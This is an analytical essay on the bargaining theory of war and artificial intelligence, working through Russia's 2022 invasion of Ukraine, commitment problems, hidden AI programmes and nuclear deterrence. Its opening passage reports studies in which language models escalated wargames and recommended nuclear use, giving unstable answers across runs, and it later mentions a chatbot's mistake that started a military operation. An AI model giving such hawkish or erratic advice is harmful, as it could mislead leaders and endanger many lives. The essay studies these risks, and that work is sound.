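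The games' rules may explain some of the aggression. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The two sides had no way to sign an agreement dividing what they were fighting over, which is the kind of settlement that states should prefer to war, according to bargaining theory. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

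Models escalate in other simulations too, but how much depends heavily on the design. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which five models controlled eight countries during a 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered questions about 76 escalation scenarios. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons.

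These rates are closer to Payne's than they look. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn. If each player had an independent 10 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, about 96 percent of the games would include at least one use.

The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the same game was run in Japanese instead of English.

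In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game they ran between two AI-controlled nuclear powers and argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) warns that when a language model also judges what happens in a game, its wording can create escalation that the players did not choose. Matlin argues that no such game should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

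Simulations with language models are evidence about how the models behave, not how governments would, because a model has no country or election to lose. The results could still matter if governments come to rely on such models for advice in a crisis. A rival would then have to guess what a government's model would advise as well as what its weapons can do. If the model's answers change from one run to the next, even the government using it may not be able to predict its advice.

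## Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a test case

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022, offers evidence of what governments believe when they are really deciding whether to fight, which wargames cannot show. Ukrainian forces captured Russian orders, foreign analysts published forecasts at the time, and Ukrainian officers have since described their own planning. The Kremlin and most foreign experts expected Russia to win within days or weeks.

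### What each side expected

Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) reconstruct Russia's plan in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Russian forces were to invade over ten days and then occupy the country, so that Russia could annex it by August. Under a schedule captured near Kyiv, one tank army was to be clearing up scattered Ukrainian units by the tenth day.

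A very small group of Russian officials planned the invasion. They assumed that speed would make any foreign response irrelevant, that removing Ukraine's leaders would free pro-Russian Ukrainians to speak up, and that control of heating, electricity and money would keep everyone else quiet. They allowed for only 40,000 additional Ukrainian troops. Surveys by the FSB, Russia's security service, had described Ukrainians as politically apathetic and distrustful of their leaders. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told British counterparts that Russia had reached conventional parity with the United States.

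Ukraine misjudged how Russia would attack. Until days before the invasion, Ukrainian intelligence thought Russia would most likely spend months trying to destabilise the country politically, then attack the eastern region of Donbas in early summer. Its worst case was an intense attack on Donbas in late February. The army kept about half of its manoeuvre forces there and planned to hold out for six weeks while the country mobilised its reserves.

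Western governments warned that Kyiv would be the main target. Ukrainian intelligence doubted this because Russia had too few troops north of the city to take it, and because intercepted messages showed that those troops did not think they were going to war. The intercepts accurately reflected what the soldiers believed, but Russian commanders had not told them about the plan.

The US government correctly predicted the invasion and publicised its intelligence partly to deter it, but was wrong about what would follow. At a hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King complained that officials had told senators Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for CSIS, Cohen and O'Brien (2024) reviewed 181 pieces of published analysis and found a similar consensus. The table gives some of the forecasts they quote.

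| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 November 2021 | CSIS scholars | Russian forces would overrun Kyiv in hours |
| 9 December 2021 | Analyst in the New York Times | Russia could devastate Ukraine's forces in the east in 30–40 minutes |
| 30 December 2021 | Analyst in the Financial Times | Russia could overrun Ukraine's army in weeks |
| 29 January 2022 | The Economist | Russia might reach Kyiv as easily as American forces reached Baghdad in 2003 |
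| Early February 2022 | Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to press reports | Kyiv could fall in 72 hours |

### What the numbers predicted

Analysts usually began with counts of troops and equipment. The artillery and tank figures below come from Zabrodskyi and colleagues, and the rest come from the foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study.

| | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
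| Active-duty troops | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 |
| Reservists | 2,000,000 | 900,000 | 2.2 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 |
| Guns and howitzers | 2,433 | 1,176 | 2.1 |
| Multiple rocket launchers | 3,547 | 1,680 | 2.1 |
| Tanks (Russian figure is for the invasion force and its proxies) | 3,200 | 900 | 3.6 |

The aircraft ratio suggests a rout, but the artillery ratio suggests a hard fight. National totals are also a poor measure of the force that invades. At the end of 2021 Russia had about 175,000 troops on the border, fewer than Ukraine's active-duty forces, to cover a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres.

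Local force ratios did not predict the outcome either. Russia surprised Ukraine and had a 12 to 1 advantage in forces north of Kyiv, but it lost the battle for the capital. Most Russian units had received their orders only a day before and lacked fuel, food, ammunition and up-to-date maps. They drove down the roads in columns, and many soldiers arrived in towns with unloaded weapons. Russian strikes hit about 75 percent of Ukraine's fixed air-defence sites in the first 48 hours but only about 10 percent of its mobile ones. Two Ukrainian artillery brigades did much to stop the advance. By the third day Russian commanders could see that the plan had failed, and after about five weeks they gave up on Kyiv and concentrated on Donbas.

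The plan worked much better in the south, where Russian forces took Melitopol and Kherson with little fighting. In June, when Ukraine was running out of shells, Russia could fire ten times as many and was advancing in Donbas. Stocks of guns and ammunition therefore predicted the later artillery war better than they had predicted the opening weeks.

Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the Russian plan could have succeeded if the army had carried it out competently. Some analysts likewise defend their forecasts by pointing to Hostomel airport, less than ten kilometres from Kyiv, where Ukrainian forces delayed a Russian airborne assault on the first day. According to the excerpts in NIPP's *Documentation 4.4* (2024), Cohen and O'Brien reply that a Russian column entering a large, hostile city would probably have got stuck, as others did in Mariupol.

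Russia's failure to take Kyiv quickly counts heavily against confident forecasts of victory, though one war cannot prove that a forecast of probable victory was wrong. A forecaster who gave Russia a 95 percent chance of taking the city quickly left a 5 percent chance of failure, while one who gave even odds left a 50 percent chance.

### Four misjudgements

Moscow did not know how weak its own forces were. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* blames poor planning, logistical problems and low readiness. A discussion among specialists for War on the Rocks added corruption and falsified reports. This resembles Davis's model of a leader who depends on a biased agency, except that Davis's leader knows about the bias. Secrecy made things worse. Even deputy heads of branches in the general staff learned of the plan only days before the invasion, so few people with relevant knowledge could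 object. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no sign that anyone had asked what would happen if a main assumption was wrong.

Ukraine's army was also stronger than Moscow thought, and its officers knew it. They had fought Russian forces since 2014, and junior officers had spent months studying the positions opposite them. High turnover among soldiers, caused by low pay, had left the country with many trained civilians, though it looked like a weakness. New Ukrainian radars could detect up to 300 aircraft at once, compared with 32 for the Soviet model they replaced. Zabrodskyi and colleagues say the Russian air force had not fully appreciated such improvements and made tactical errors as a result.

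The third misjudgement was about Ukrainian resolve. Moscow expected officials to flee or cooperate, and on the second day of the invasion President Vladimir Putin publicly urged Ukrainian soldiers not to resist. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds) describes the invasion as the intended culmination of a long unconventional campaign. If Ukraine had collapsed politically, the number of its tanks would hardly have mattered. Many foreign analysts also doubted that Russian-speaking Ukrainians would fight. Kyiv had better evidence of its army's morale, but even it could not be sure how millions of civilians would react.

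Moscow underestimated Western support. In spring 2021 it massed troops near Ukraine, watched how foreign governments responded, and concluded that it could complete its preparations faster than they could send help. Zabrodskyi and colleagues call this confidence an important reason for the invasion. Many Western governments hesitated to send advanced weapons because they too expected Ukraine to lose, and its survival changed their minds. They were not hiding a decision to support Ukraine on a large scale. The case therefore differs from the secret alliances that Bas and Schub studied, in which a state already knows that it has an ally.

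Expecting a ten-day war would have led Russia to demand more in bargaining, both because victory seemed likely and because the expected losses were small. Suppose Russia gave itself a 95 percent chance of controlling Ukraine and expected losses equal to 5 percent of the value of what was at stake. It would have accepted no less than 90 percent of that value in a settlement. If Ukraine gave itself a 40 percent chance of survival and expected losses of 10 percent, it would have accepted no less than 30 percent, so no settlement could have satisfied both. If Russia had instead expected a 60 percent chance of success and losses of 20 percent, it would have accepted 40 percent, and many settlements would have been better for both than war.

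### Did Ukraine know something it could not show?

Private information can explain the invasion only if Ukraine knew something about its own strength or resolve that it could not credibly reveal. A Russian mistake alone is not enough.

Some of the evidence fits the private-information explanation. The Ukrainian military expressed confidence before the invasion, and one report that Cohen and O'Brien quote called this "difficult to understand" given the state of its forces. In the bargaining models, outsiders discount such claims because a weak army would make them too. Some of Ukraine's strength also depended on secrecy. It began moving ammunition out of its main depots a week before the invasion, and moved aircraft and air defences only hours before. If Ukraine had revealed their destinations to prove to Moscow that they would survive the first strikes, Russia could have attacked them there.

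Full mobilisation was the strongest costly signal Ukraine could have sent, but it would have badly damaged the economy, and Russia could have kept up the threat for months. The Ukrainian government also avoided preparing publicly for a massive assault, partly in the hope of averting one.

Much of what Moscow missed was not secret, though. Ukraine had 900,000 reservists according to published figures, but the Russian plan assumed only 40,000 extra Ukrainian troops. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the planners chose the lower figure because they expected to win before Ukraine could mobilise. The fighting in Donbas had been visible for eight years, and Russia had made no significant advance there since early 2015. British, Canadian and American trainers had also seen the Ukrainian army up close. According to the historian Hew Strachan, who wrote the foreword to the CSIS study, Britain filed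 its trainers' reports separately and did not pass them up. If friendly governments overlooked information they already had, Ukraine disclosing more might not have changed Moscow's mind.

Kyiv's own mistake is a further difficulty for this account. Kyiv did not expect an attack on the capital, so it could not have been bargaining over one. Russia was also hiding what it intended to do in order to gain surprise, as in Lindsey's model, but this secrecy left its own troops unprepared.

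### A mistake that outsiders shared

Many Western analysts, who had no reason to flatter the Kremlin, reached the same conclusion as it did. Their agreement makes it harder to blame the invasion on one leader's irrationality, as Debs points out in the 2024 paper on unequal power. Both Moscow and its observers may have put too much weight on Russia's larger and recently modernised forces.

The agreement among analysts is weaker evidence than it looks because their estimates were not fully independent. Cohen and O'Brien found that between 10 and 20 people dominated the field and regularly cited one another. Most specialised in Russia rather than Ukraine, and major think tanks published fewer than five reports on a possible war from the Ukrainian perspective. Two retired American generals, Ben Hodges and Mark Hertling, were much more optimistic about Ukraine, and some of the other optimists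 had trained its soldiers.

Some analysts dispute the harsh verdict on the forecasters. *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024), a critique of the CSIS study, emphasises that the start, course and end of wars are inherently hard to predict. *Start with the Political* (War on the Rocks, 2022), by a specialist on the Russian military, traces the army's poor performance to Moscow's political assumptions. RAND compared the invasion with its earlier wargames and found that Russian forces had not followed their own planning principles. On this view, analysts misjudged how Russia's leaders would use the army more than they misjudged what it could do.

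Cohen and O'Brien answer that a better plan would not have fixed the Russian army's supply problems or the tactics that exposed its armoured columns to ambush. A state's chance of winning depends on both its plan and its army, and nobody could have learned from counting equipment that Russia would attack along so many routes with so few troops.

The mistaken expectation of a quick Russian victory, which Moscow shared with foreign observers, cannot by itself explain the war. If Kyiv had also expected to lose within days, it would have had strong reasons to make concessions. But Ukrainian units believed they were better trained than the Russians facing them, and their commanders planned for weeks of heavy fighting. The disagreement that mattered for bargaining was between Moscow and Kyiv, and the foreign consensus helps explain only Moscow's side of it.

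### Putin's aims and Russian promises

A third explanation puts more weight on Russia's aims than on who expected to win. In July 2021 Putin published an essay describing Russians and Ukrainians as parts of a shared civilisation, and accused the government in Kyiv of serving hostile foreign powers. Zabrodskyi and colleagues write that the invasion's strategic objective was to subjugate the Ukrainian state. A government with that objective has little interest in a compromise that leaves its neighbour independent.

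But Putin had held power for more than two decades without attempting to conquer all of Ukraine. The aim may help explain why Russia wanted to control Ukraine, but the belief that control would be easy to gain better explains why it attacked on this scale.

Ukraine also had reason to doubt that concessions would satisfy Russia. It had given up nuclear weapons in 1994 in exchange for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. If Ukraine had agreed to disarm, it would have been less able to resist any further demand, much as Finland feared in 1939. This commitment problem would have existed even if both sides had judged each other's strength correctly.

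Russia may have had a commitment problem of its own, if it feared that Ukraine was becoming too strong to control. Ukraine had doubled its artillery battalions by 2019, and its first battalion of Neptune anti-ship missiles was due in April 2022. But Russian officials who expected Ukraine's existing army to collapse in ten days were not much impressed by these improvements. They may have worried more about Ukraine's growing ties with the West. That worry would be consistent with underestimating Ukraine's army, because a state has more reason to attack a country that looks weak now but may be stronger later.

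The evidence does not show whether Russia would have invaded if its leaders had accurately predicted how the war would go. Russia kept fighting after its original plan failed, which suggests that it valued its aims highly. But the decision to keep fighting is weak evidence that it would have invaded anyway, because a leader who ends a war without success may suffer politically.

### Debs on unequal power

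Debs begins the 2024 paper by noting that Russia had about five times Ukraine's strength on a standard index of national capabilities. In the paper's model, two states divide the income from a territory in each of two periods. State A, the stronger, makes an offer, and the two fight if state B refuses it. The winner of a decisive fight takes all the income in both periods. If the fight is indecisive, neither state receives the first period's income, and A makes a new offer in the second.

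Suppose that if B's army is weak, a fight would be decisive 90 percent of the time and B would win 10 percent of the decisive fights. If the army is capable, those figures are 50 percent and 30 percent. Fighting costs each side 5 percent of one period's income, the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first, and an offer that B accepts at the start holds for both periods. If there were only one period, A would make a harsh offer, risking war, when it thought B had less than a 9 percent chance of being capable. With two periods, that threshold rises to 20 percent, because better terms would last longer and an enemy that collapsed in the first battle could demand nothing afterwards.

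Russia's plan closely matches this part of the argument, since Moscow hoped for such a collapse. Ukraine's plan to hold out for six weeks also fits the weak state's hope of surviving the first attack. There is less evidence that Ukraine shared the second half of that hope, that the strong state will then tire of the war. Ukraine's military planning shows how the army meant to survive, but not whether the government expected Russia to give up.

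In the version where both sides are optimistic, Debs assumes that differences in military capability affect the value of war for the weak state more than differences in resolve do. This assumption is doubtful for Ukraine. Zabrodskyi and colleagues say that the determination of Ukrainian troops, rather than their capabilities, slowed the Russian advance in Donbas.

Debs also finds that a strong state's inability to promise future restraint does not in itself make war more likely, because the weak state can demand more at the start to compensate. Ukraine could not easily have done this if Russia's terms included disarmament, because Russia could have taken back any concession once Ukraine had given up its weapons.

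### From the first talks to late 2026

In the first weeks of the war, Russia learned that it could not take Kyiv quickly, and Ukraine learned that its army could survive. If mistaken expectations had been the only obstacle to a settlement, this should have made one much easier to reach. In Istanbul at the end of March 2022, Ukraine offered neutrality in return for outside security guarantees, but the talks produced no settlement. Further direct talks in Istanbul in 2025 led to prisoner exchanges but not to a general ceasefire.

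Russia discovered its mistake quickly, and Weisiger found that overconfident leaders usually do, but the war was still going on in December 2026. Because weapons changed within months, the two sides may have continued to disagree somewhat about their relative strength. The issues in the latest talks suggest that there were other obstacles to a settlement as well.

Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) summarises an Economist report on an American plan from October. Under the plan, Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in exchange for investment and EU membership, and Russia would get some sanctions relief. Kyiv refused to surrender territory, while Putin insisted that Donbas had always been Russian.

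Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, in the first direct talks for nine months. YAC News' *Russia demands talks on crippling NATO before Ukraine ceasefire* (2026) reports that Russia wanted to discuss pulling NATO back to its 1997 positions before any ceasefire. Lippold's *Peace Talks or a New Map of Europe?* (2026), an essay strongly critical of Moscow, reports that Russia also demanded all of Donbas, including land it had not captured, and that progress was limited to prisoner exchanges and local truces. Davyd Arakhamia, one of the Ukrainian negotiators, was more hopeful and said the talks could succeed before the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026).

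By the end of November, Ukraine was prepared to stop fighting along the existing front line without recognising Russia's annexations. *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) identifies Russia's territorial demands and its opposition to European security forces as the major obstacles. On 4 December, European, Ukrainian and American officials met to agree on their positions for further talks (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*).

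Russia's demand for the part of Donbas it has not captured may reflect a remaining disagreement about whether it can take that land by force. Russia has more reason to insist on the land if it expects to capture it, and Ukraine has more reason to refuse if it expects to hold it. The two sides may also disagree about how long Western help will last. According to *Trump Envoys Tell Moscow Time Is Running Out for Ukraine Peace Deal*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, American envoys warned Moscow that a tougher Congress might send Ukraine more aid. The envoys were trying to change Russia's expectations, but Moscow had reason to discount the warning because the envoys wanted a deal.

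Other proposals address the different problem of stopping Russia from attacking again after a settlement. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) describes European plans for working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, security guarantees and the future of European security. A snapback would restore sanctions if Russia broke an agreement. Sanctions and guarantees would matter less if the only difficulty were agreeing on who was stronger.

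### What the case implies for AI

AI did not cause the misjudgement of 2022. The main errors concerned supplies, training, planning, morale and foreign help, all of which governments also misjudged in wars fought before computers existed. The case supports the claim that an army's visible forces can be a poor guide to how it will perform. But it also suggests that armies are already so hard to judge that AI would add much to the difficulty only if it concealed a great deal.

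Some of the strength that equipment counts missed came from software. Ukrainian artillery units used a mapping and fire-control program called Kropyva, which cut the time they needed to deploy by 80 percent and the time to start firing back at enemy guns by 90 percent, without adding any guns. Counting howitzers in satellite images would not have captured this improvement, but an analyst could have accounted for it by talking to the soldiers who used the program or watching them train.

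AI-enabled analysis might not have corrected the forecasts either. A language model trained on what experts published in January 2022 would probably have repeated their consensus, and Russian software that relied on falsified readiness reports would have overrated the Russian army. Better analysis depended on available evidence that few decision-makers used, such as the British trainers' reports.

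## Objections to private information as an explanation of war

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* argues that long wars are hard to explain with private information. Armies that have fought each other for years have had plenty of time to learn how strong the other is, so ignorance of this seems a poor explanation of why they keep fighting. In Ukraine, for example, Russia's plan for a ten-day victory failed almost at once, but the war was still going on more than four years later.

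Powell also thinks the account misreads how some wars began. In the 1930s Britain made concessions to Germany while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. By 1939 British leaders were fairly sure that no concession would satisfy him, and they went to war. In the private-information models, greater certainty about an opponent usually makes a settlement easier.

The objection about long wars is weaker than it was in 2006. Fearon and Jin have since shown that wars over hidden strength can last for years, because a weak state that makes concessions reveals its weakness. The British case is harder to answer, because Britain had learned that Hitler would not keep a deal.

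### Wars caused by shifting power

States with no secrets can still go to war if one of them is about to become much stronger. Suppose the disputed province yields an income of 1 in each of two years, and the winner of a war keeps all the income from then on. B is stronger this year and would win with probability 0.7, but A has an AI programme that will cut B's chance to 0.2 next year. War costs each side 0.1, and both governments know all these numbers.

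B expects 1.3 from fighting now, which is 0.7 of two years' income minus the cost of war. If B waits, it can get at most 1 this year, even if A gives up everything, and only 0.1 next year, because A will then offer no more than B could expect from war. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1, so B attacks. Both would do better if B took 0.7 of the income each year, which would give B 1.4 and A 0.6, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 from war. But B knows that A would have no reason to give B that share next year.

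A smaller shift would not cause a war. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B could expect 0.4 next year, and A could keep the peace by giving B 0.9 this year. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power are a common cause of several kinds of commitment problem that look different. If AI can change the military balance within a year or two, it could produce such shifts even between governments that know everything about each other's systems.

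### When a rival's progress is hidden

The two explanations can also work together. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that a state usually chooses to build the weapons that will make it stronger. If its rival could see the programme start, the threat of attack would often prevent it, so the danger of war arises when the rival cannot see it.

In the example, suppose A decides in secret whether to start its AI programme, and B receives 0.8 of this year's income. Without the programme, B's chance of winning stays at 0.7 and B gets 0.6 next year, for a total of 1.4. With the programme, B gets only 0.1 next year, for a total of 0.9. Fighting now is still worth 1.3 to B, so B attacks if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that A has a secret programme.

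If B could see whether A had started the programme, A would not start it, because A would get less from the resulting war than from peace. If B cannot see this and the programme reduces A's payoff by 0.2, then in equilibrium A starts it 20 percent of the time and B attacks 60 percent of the time. In four out of five of those attacks, A has no programme. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the United States attacked partly to stop weapons programmes that Iraq had already suspended.

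In this example, A and B agree about who would win a war today, but B fears what A may be able to do next year, and that fear depends on what B cannot observe. Secret AI research could therefore contribute to a war even if both governments judged the current military balance correctly.

Governments may also hesitate to attack when they know little about a rival's AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. It adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

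Which effect is larger depends on how much B would lose by attacking. If B lost a further 0.3 by striking a nuclear-armed A, it would attack only if it put the chance of a secret programme above 80 percent. But Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that some attacks on AI targets would require very little investment. A government might order a cyberattack on weaker evidence than it would need to launch missiles.

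### Delay instead of war

Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar question whether private information must lead to war. In their model in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (2008), two states exchange offers, and if the states are patient enough, private information delays an agreement but does not prevent it.

The ultimatum example shows how exchanging offers can prevent war. When B was equally likely to be weak or strong, A offered it 0.2 of the province, and a strong B fought. If B could reply with a demand, it could ask for 0.5 instead of fighting. A weak B would ask for the same, so A would learn nothing from the demand and would still expect 0.45 from war. A would rather accept the demand and keep 0.5. Its harsh opening offer would then delay the settlement without causing a war.

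This does not work if B's possible advantage is large enough. A strong B, which has the hidden AI system, needs 0.7, leaving A with 0.3. A expects 0.35 from fighting a B of unknown strength, so it refuses. Fey and Ramsay proved that no procedure can guarantee peace in cases like this.

The assumption that states are patient is also doubtful for some kinds of military AI. A state whose advantage depends on a flaw in the enemy's software may lose that advantage at the next update, which gives it a reason to fight before the talks end.

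### Whether anyone could predict such a war

If a government's secrets determine whether a dispute ends in war, outsiders cannot know in advance which disputes will. Lake and Wan credit this point to Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). The error term is the part of an outcome that a statistical model leaves unexplained. Gartzke argues that when states bargain, they take account of what both can observe, so the remaining causes of war are things that researchers cannot observe either.

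The argument rules out only predictions about single disputes, so evidence from many disputes could still count against the theory. Similarly, an insurer cannot tell which house will burn down but can still find that wooden houses burn more often. In the earlier example where A put the chance of a strong B at 0.65, a forecaster who understood the model perfectly could not say which crises would end in war. But the forecaster could predict that about 65 in 100 crises would end in war if strong Bs had the hidden AI system, and that none would if they did not.

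The US government predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but only after Russia had begun preparing to attack. Gartzke's argument concerns an earlier stage, when neither side has decided to fight and outsiders are trying to judge whether bargaining will fail.

A single war is weak evidence for or against the claim that private information about military AI causes war. Even if historians discovered that one side had a secret AI system, they would need to know how often similar disputes with similar secrets had ended peacefully.

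### Bad judgement instead of secrecy

*Rationalist Explanations for War?* (Kirshner 2000) argues that governments can disagree about who would win a war even without private information, since experts with the same facts often disagree. If Kirshner is right, governments could open every laboratory and test range to each other and still disagree about the outcome.

In 1995, Fearon set such disagreements aside as bounded rationality, without showing that they are rare. His chapter in Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), gives a reason to expect them to continue. He says AI might improve models and simulations of war, but that it would be very difficult to tell whether their forecasts were better or highly misleading, because there are no real test data for most of the events that matter. Two governments with excellent software could therefore each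 trust their own forecast and still disagree.

The Iraq war of 2003 involved both secrecy and bad judgement. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), Lake finds that bargaining theory explains part of it. The United States doubted that Saddam Hussein would stay disarmed, which is a commitment problem, and he had reasons to keep other enemies, especially Iran, guessing about his weapons. But the standard models have only two players, and Hussein was dealing with Iran and opponents at home as well as the United States. Lake also stresses the cost of governing Iraq after the war, which those models leave out.

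His most serious criticism is that the main failures of information came more from biased thinking on both sides than from deliberate deception. Iraqi leaders discounted signs that the Americans would march on Baghdad, and American leaders gave little weight to warnings about the occupation. More disclosure would not have helped much if leaders ignored the information they already had.

Lake and Wan likewise consider the rationality of decision-makers the major challenge to bargaining theory. Some researchers have responded by adding reasoning errors to the models. Others look for leaders' personal but rational motives, since a war that damages a country may still help the leader who starts it. This second approach can explain some apparently foolish wars, but it makes private information about military strength less important, because such a leader might fight even with accurate information.

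### Six paths from AI to war

Research on AI and war has concentrated on other dangers. Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND examined six of them in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, July 2025). The first two columns of the table follow RAND's summary of the article, and the third relates each danger to bargaining theory.

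| Path | How AI might contribute to war | Closest problem in bargaining theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in the balance of power | Leaders see new opportunities for aggression | Private information, if the other side has not recognised the shift |
| Preventive war | Leaders attack before a rival gains a large advantage | Commitment problem |
| Lower costs of aggression | War costs fewer lives and less equipment | A narrower bargaining range |
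| Upheaval at home | Leaders start a foreign conflict to deflect anger | Leaders who gain from a war that hurts the country |
| Accidents | AI takes military action that nobody intended | None, because nobody has decided to fight |
| Distorted decisions | AI gives leaders wrong or very hawkish advice | Mistaken beliefs, with or without secrets |

Burdette and colleagues conclude that none of these paths is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the remaining risk. Private information matters to the first path, a new opportunity for aggression, although they do not list it as a separate path. When both sides can see that one has become stronger, the other can concede more and avoid a war. The opportunity is most dangerous when the victim does not know that its position has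 worsened.

The objection is strongest for accidents. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues cites strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. An accident can still provoke a crisis, but leaders then have to choose whether to fight. The American operation against a Chinese ship in 2026 is an example of distorted decisions. It began with a chatbot's mistake, and officials cancelled it in time, as Burdette and colleagues would expect.

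Mueller calls preventive attack the path most relevant to a race for AGI. He adds that China might have no interest in attacking, because it could let the Americans develop AGI first, copy their work, and try to put it to better use. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

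The two-year example suggests one reason for this difference. B was willing to attack because it was stronger than A at the time. If B's chance of winning were only 0.4, war would be worth 0.7 to it, and A could satisfy it by giving up most of this year's income. But the result depends on how long the winner keeps its gains. Over ten years, with B's chance of winning falling from 0.4 to 0.05 after the first year, war now would be worth 3.9 to B and waiting at most 1.35. A state that expected victory to bring permanent domination might therefore attack even from a weak position.

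Leaders would have to believe in such an advantage before they acted on it. According to Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, the RAND work finds that a race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, so explaining to policymakers how transformative AI might be could make a preventive attack more likely. Rendall and colleagues think many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would reduce the risk of preventive war but also leave them less prepared for other dangers.

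### The nuclear limit on a hidden advantage

Fearon argues in a 2025 chapter that AI will not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, however far ahead it gets. Nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by either.

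To escape this limit, a state would need to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop nearly all of those that survived. Fearon doubts that AI could make either reliable. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. A strike that depended on 1,000 independent steps would succeed about 37 percent of the time if each step had a 99.9 percent chance of working, and about 90 percent of the time if each had a 99.99 percent chance. An attacker could not tell these two cases apart without fighting the war.

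The defender could also make its forces and command systems harder to attack. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, add decoys, or choose where its forces go at random, which no software could predict. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into large lakes within their own borders.

The risk of nuclear war reduces what a state could gain from a hidden AI advantage. In the ultimatum example, A risked war over the hidden AI system whenever it believed the chance that B was strong was below 0.71. If both states had nuclear weapons, each might believe that war had a 1 percent chance of leading to a nuclear exchange, and might value the loss from that exchange at 20 times the province's value. This would add 0.2 to each side's expected cost of war, and A would then risk war only if it believed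 the chance that B was strong was below about 0.45.

States with nuclear weapons still have private information when they bargain. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the prize matters more in an auction, so private information about resolve becomes more important and private information about strength becomes less important. AI probably does less to conceal resolve than to conceal strength.

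The limit also applies only to some wars. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear state may not be willing to risk its cities over distant or minor territory. Fearon expects AI to matter in such cases, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A secret advantage of that kind could still affect whether China attacked.

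Fearon is less worried about secret cyber capabilities when both sides have them. A government that might have been hacked cannot be sure its own operations will work, which he suggests could make states slightly more reluctant to attack. The undetected cyberattacks that worry Rendall and colleagues could have the opposite effect. Fearon's argument requires leaders to allow for attacks they have not detected, which overconfident leaders may fail to do. He concedes that a large one-sided cyber advantage could greatly strengthen conventional operations, at least for a time.

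### Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

The main counterargument comes from Pimpale (2026), who argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

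Pimpale suggests that AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, which would kill fewer people and might make leaders less reluctant to use them.

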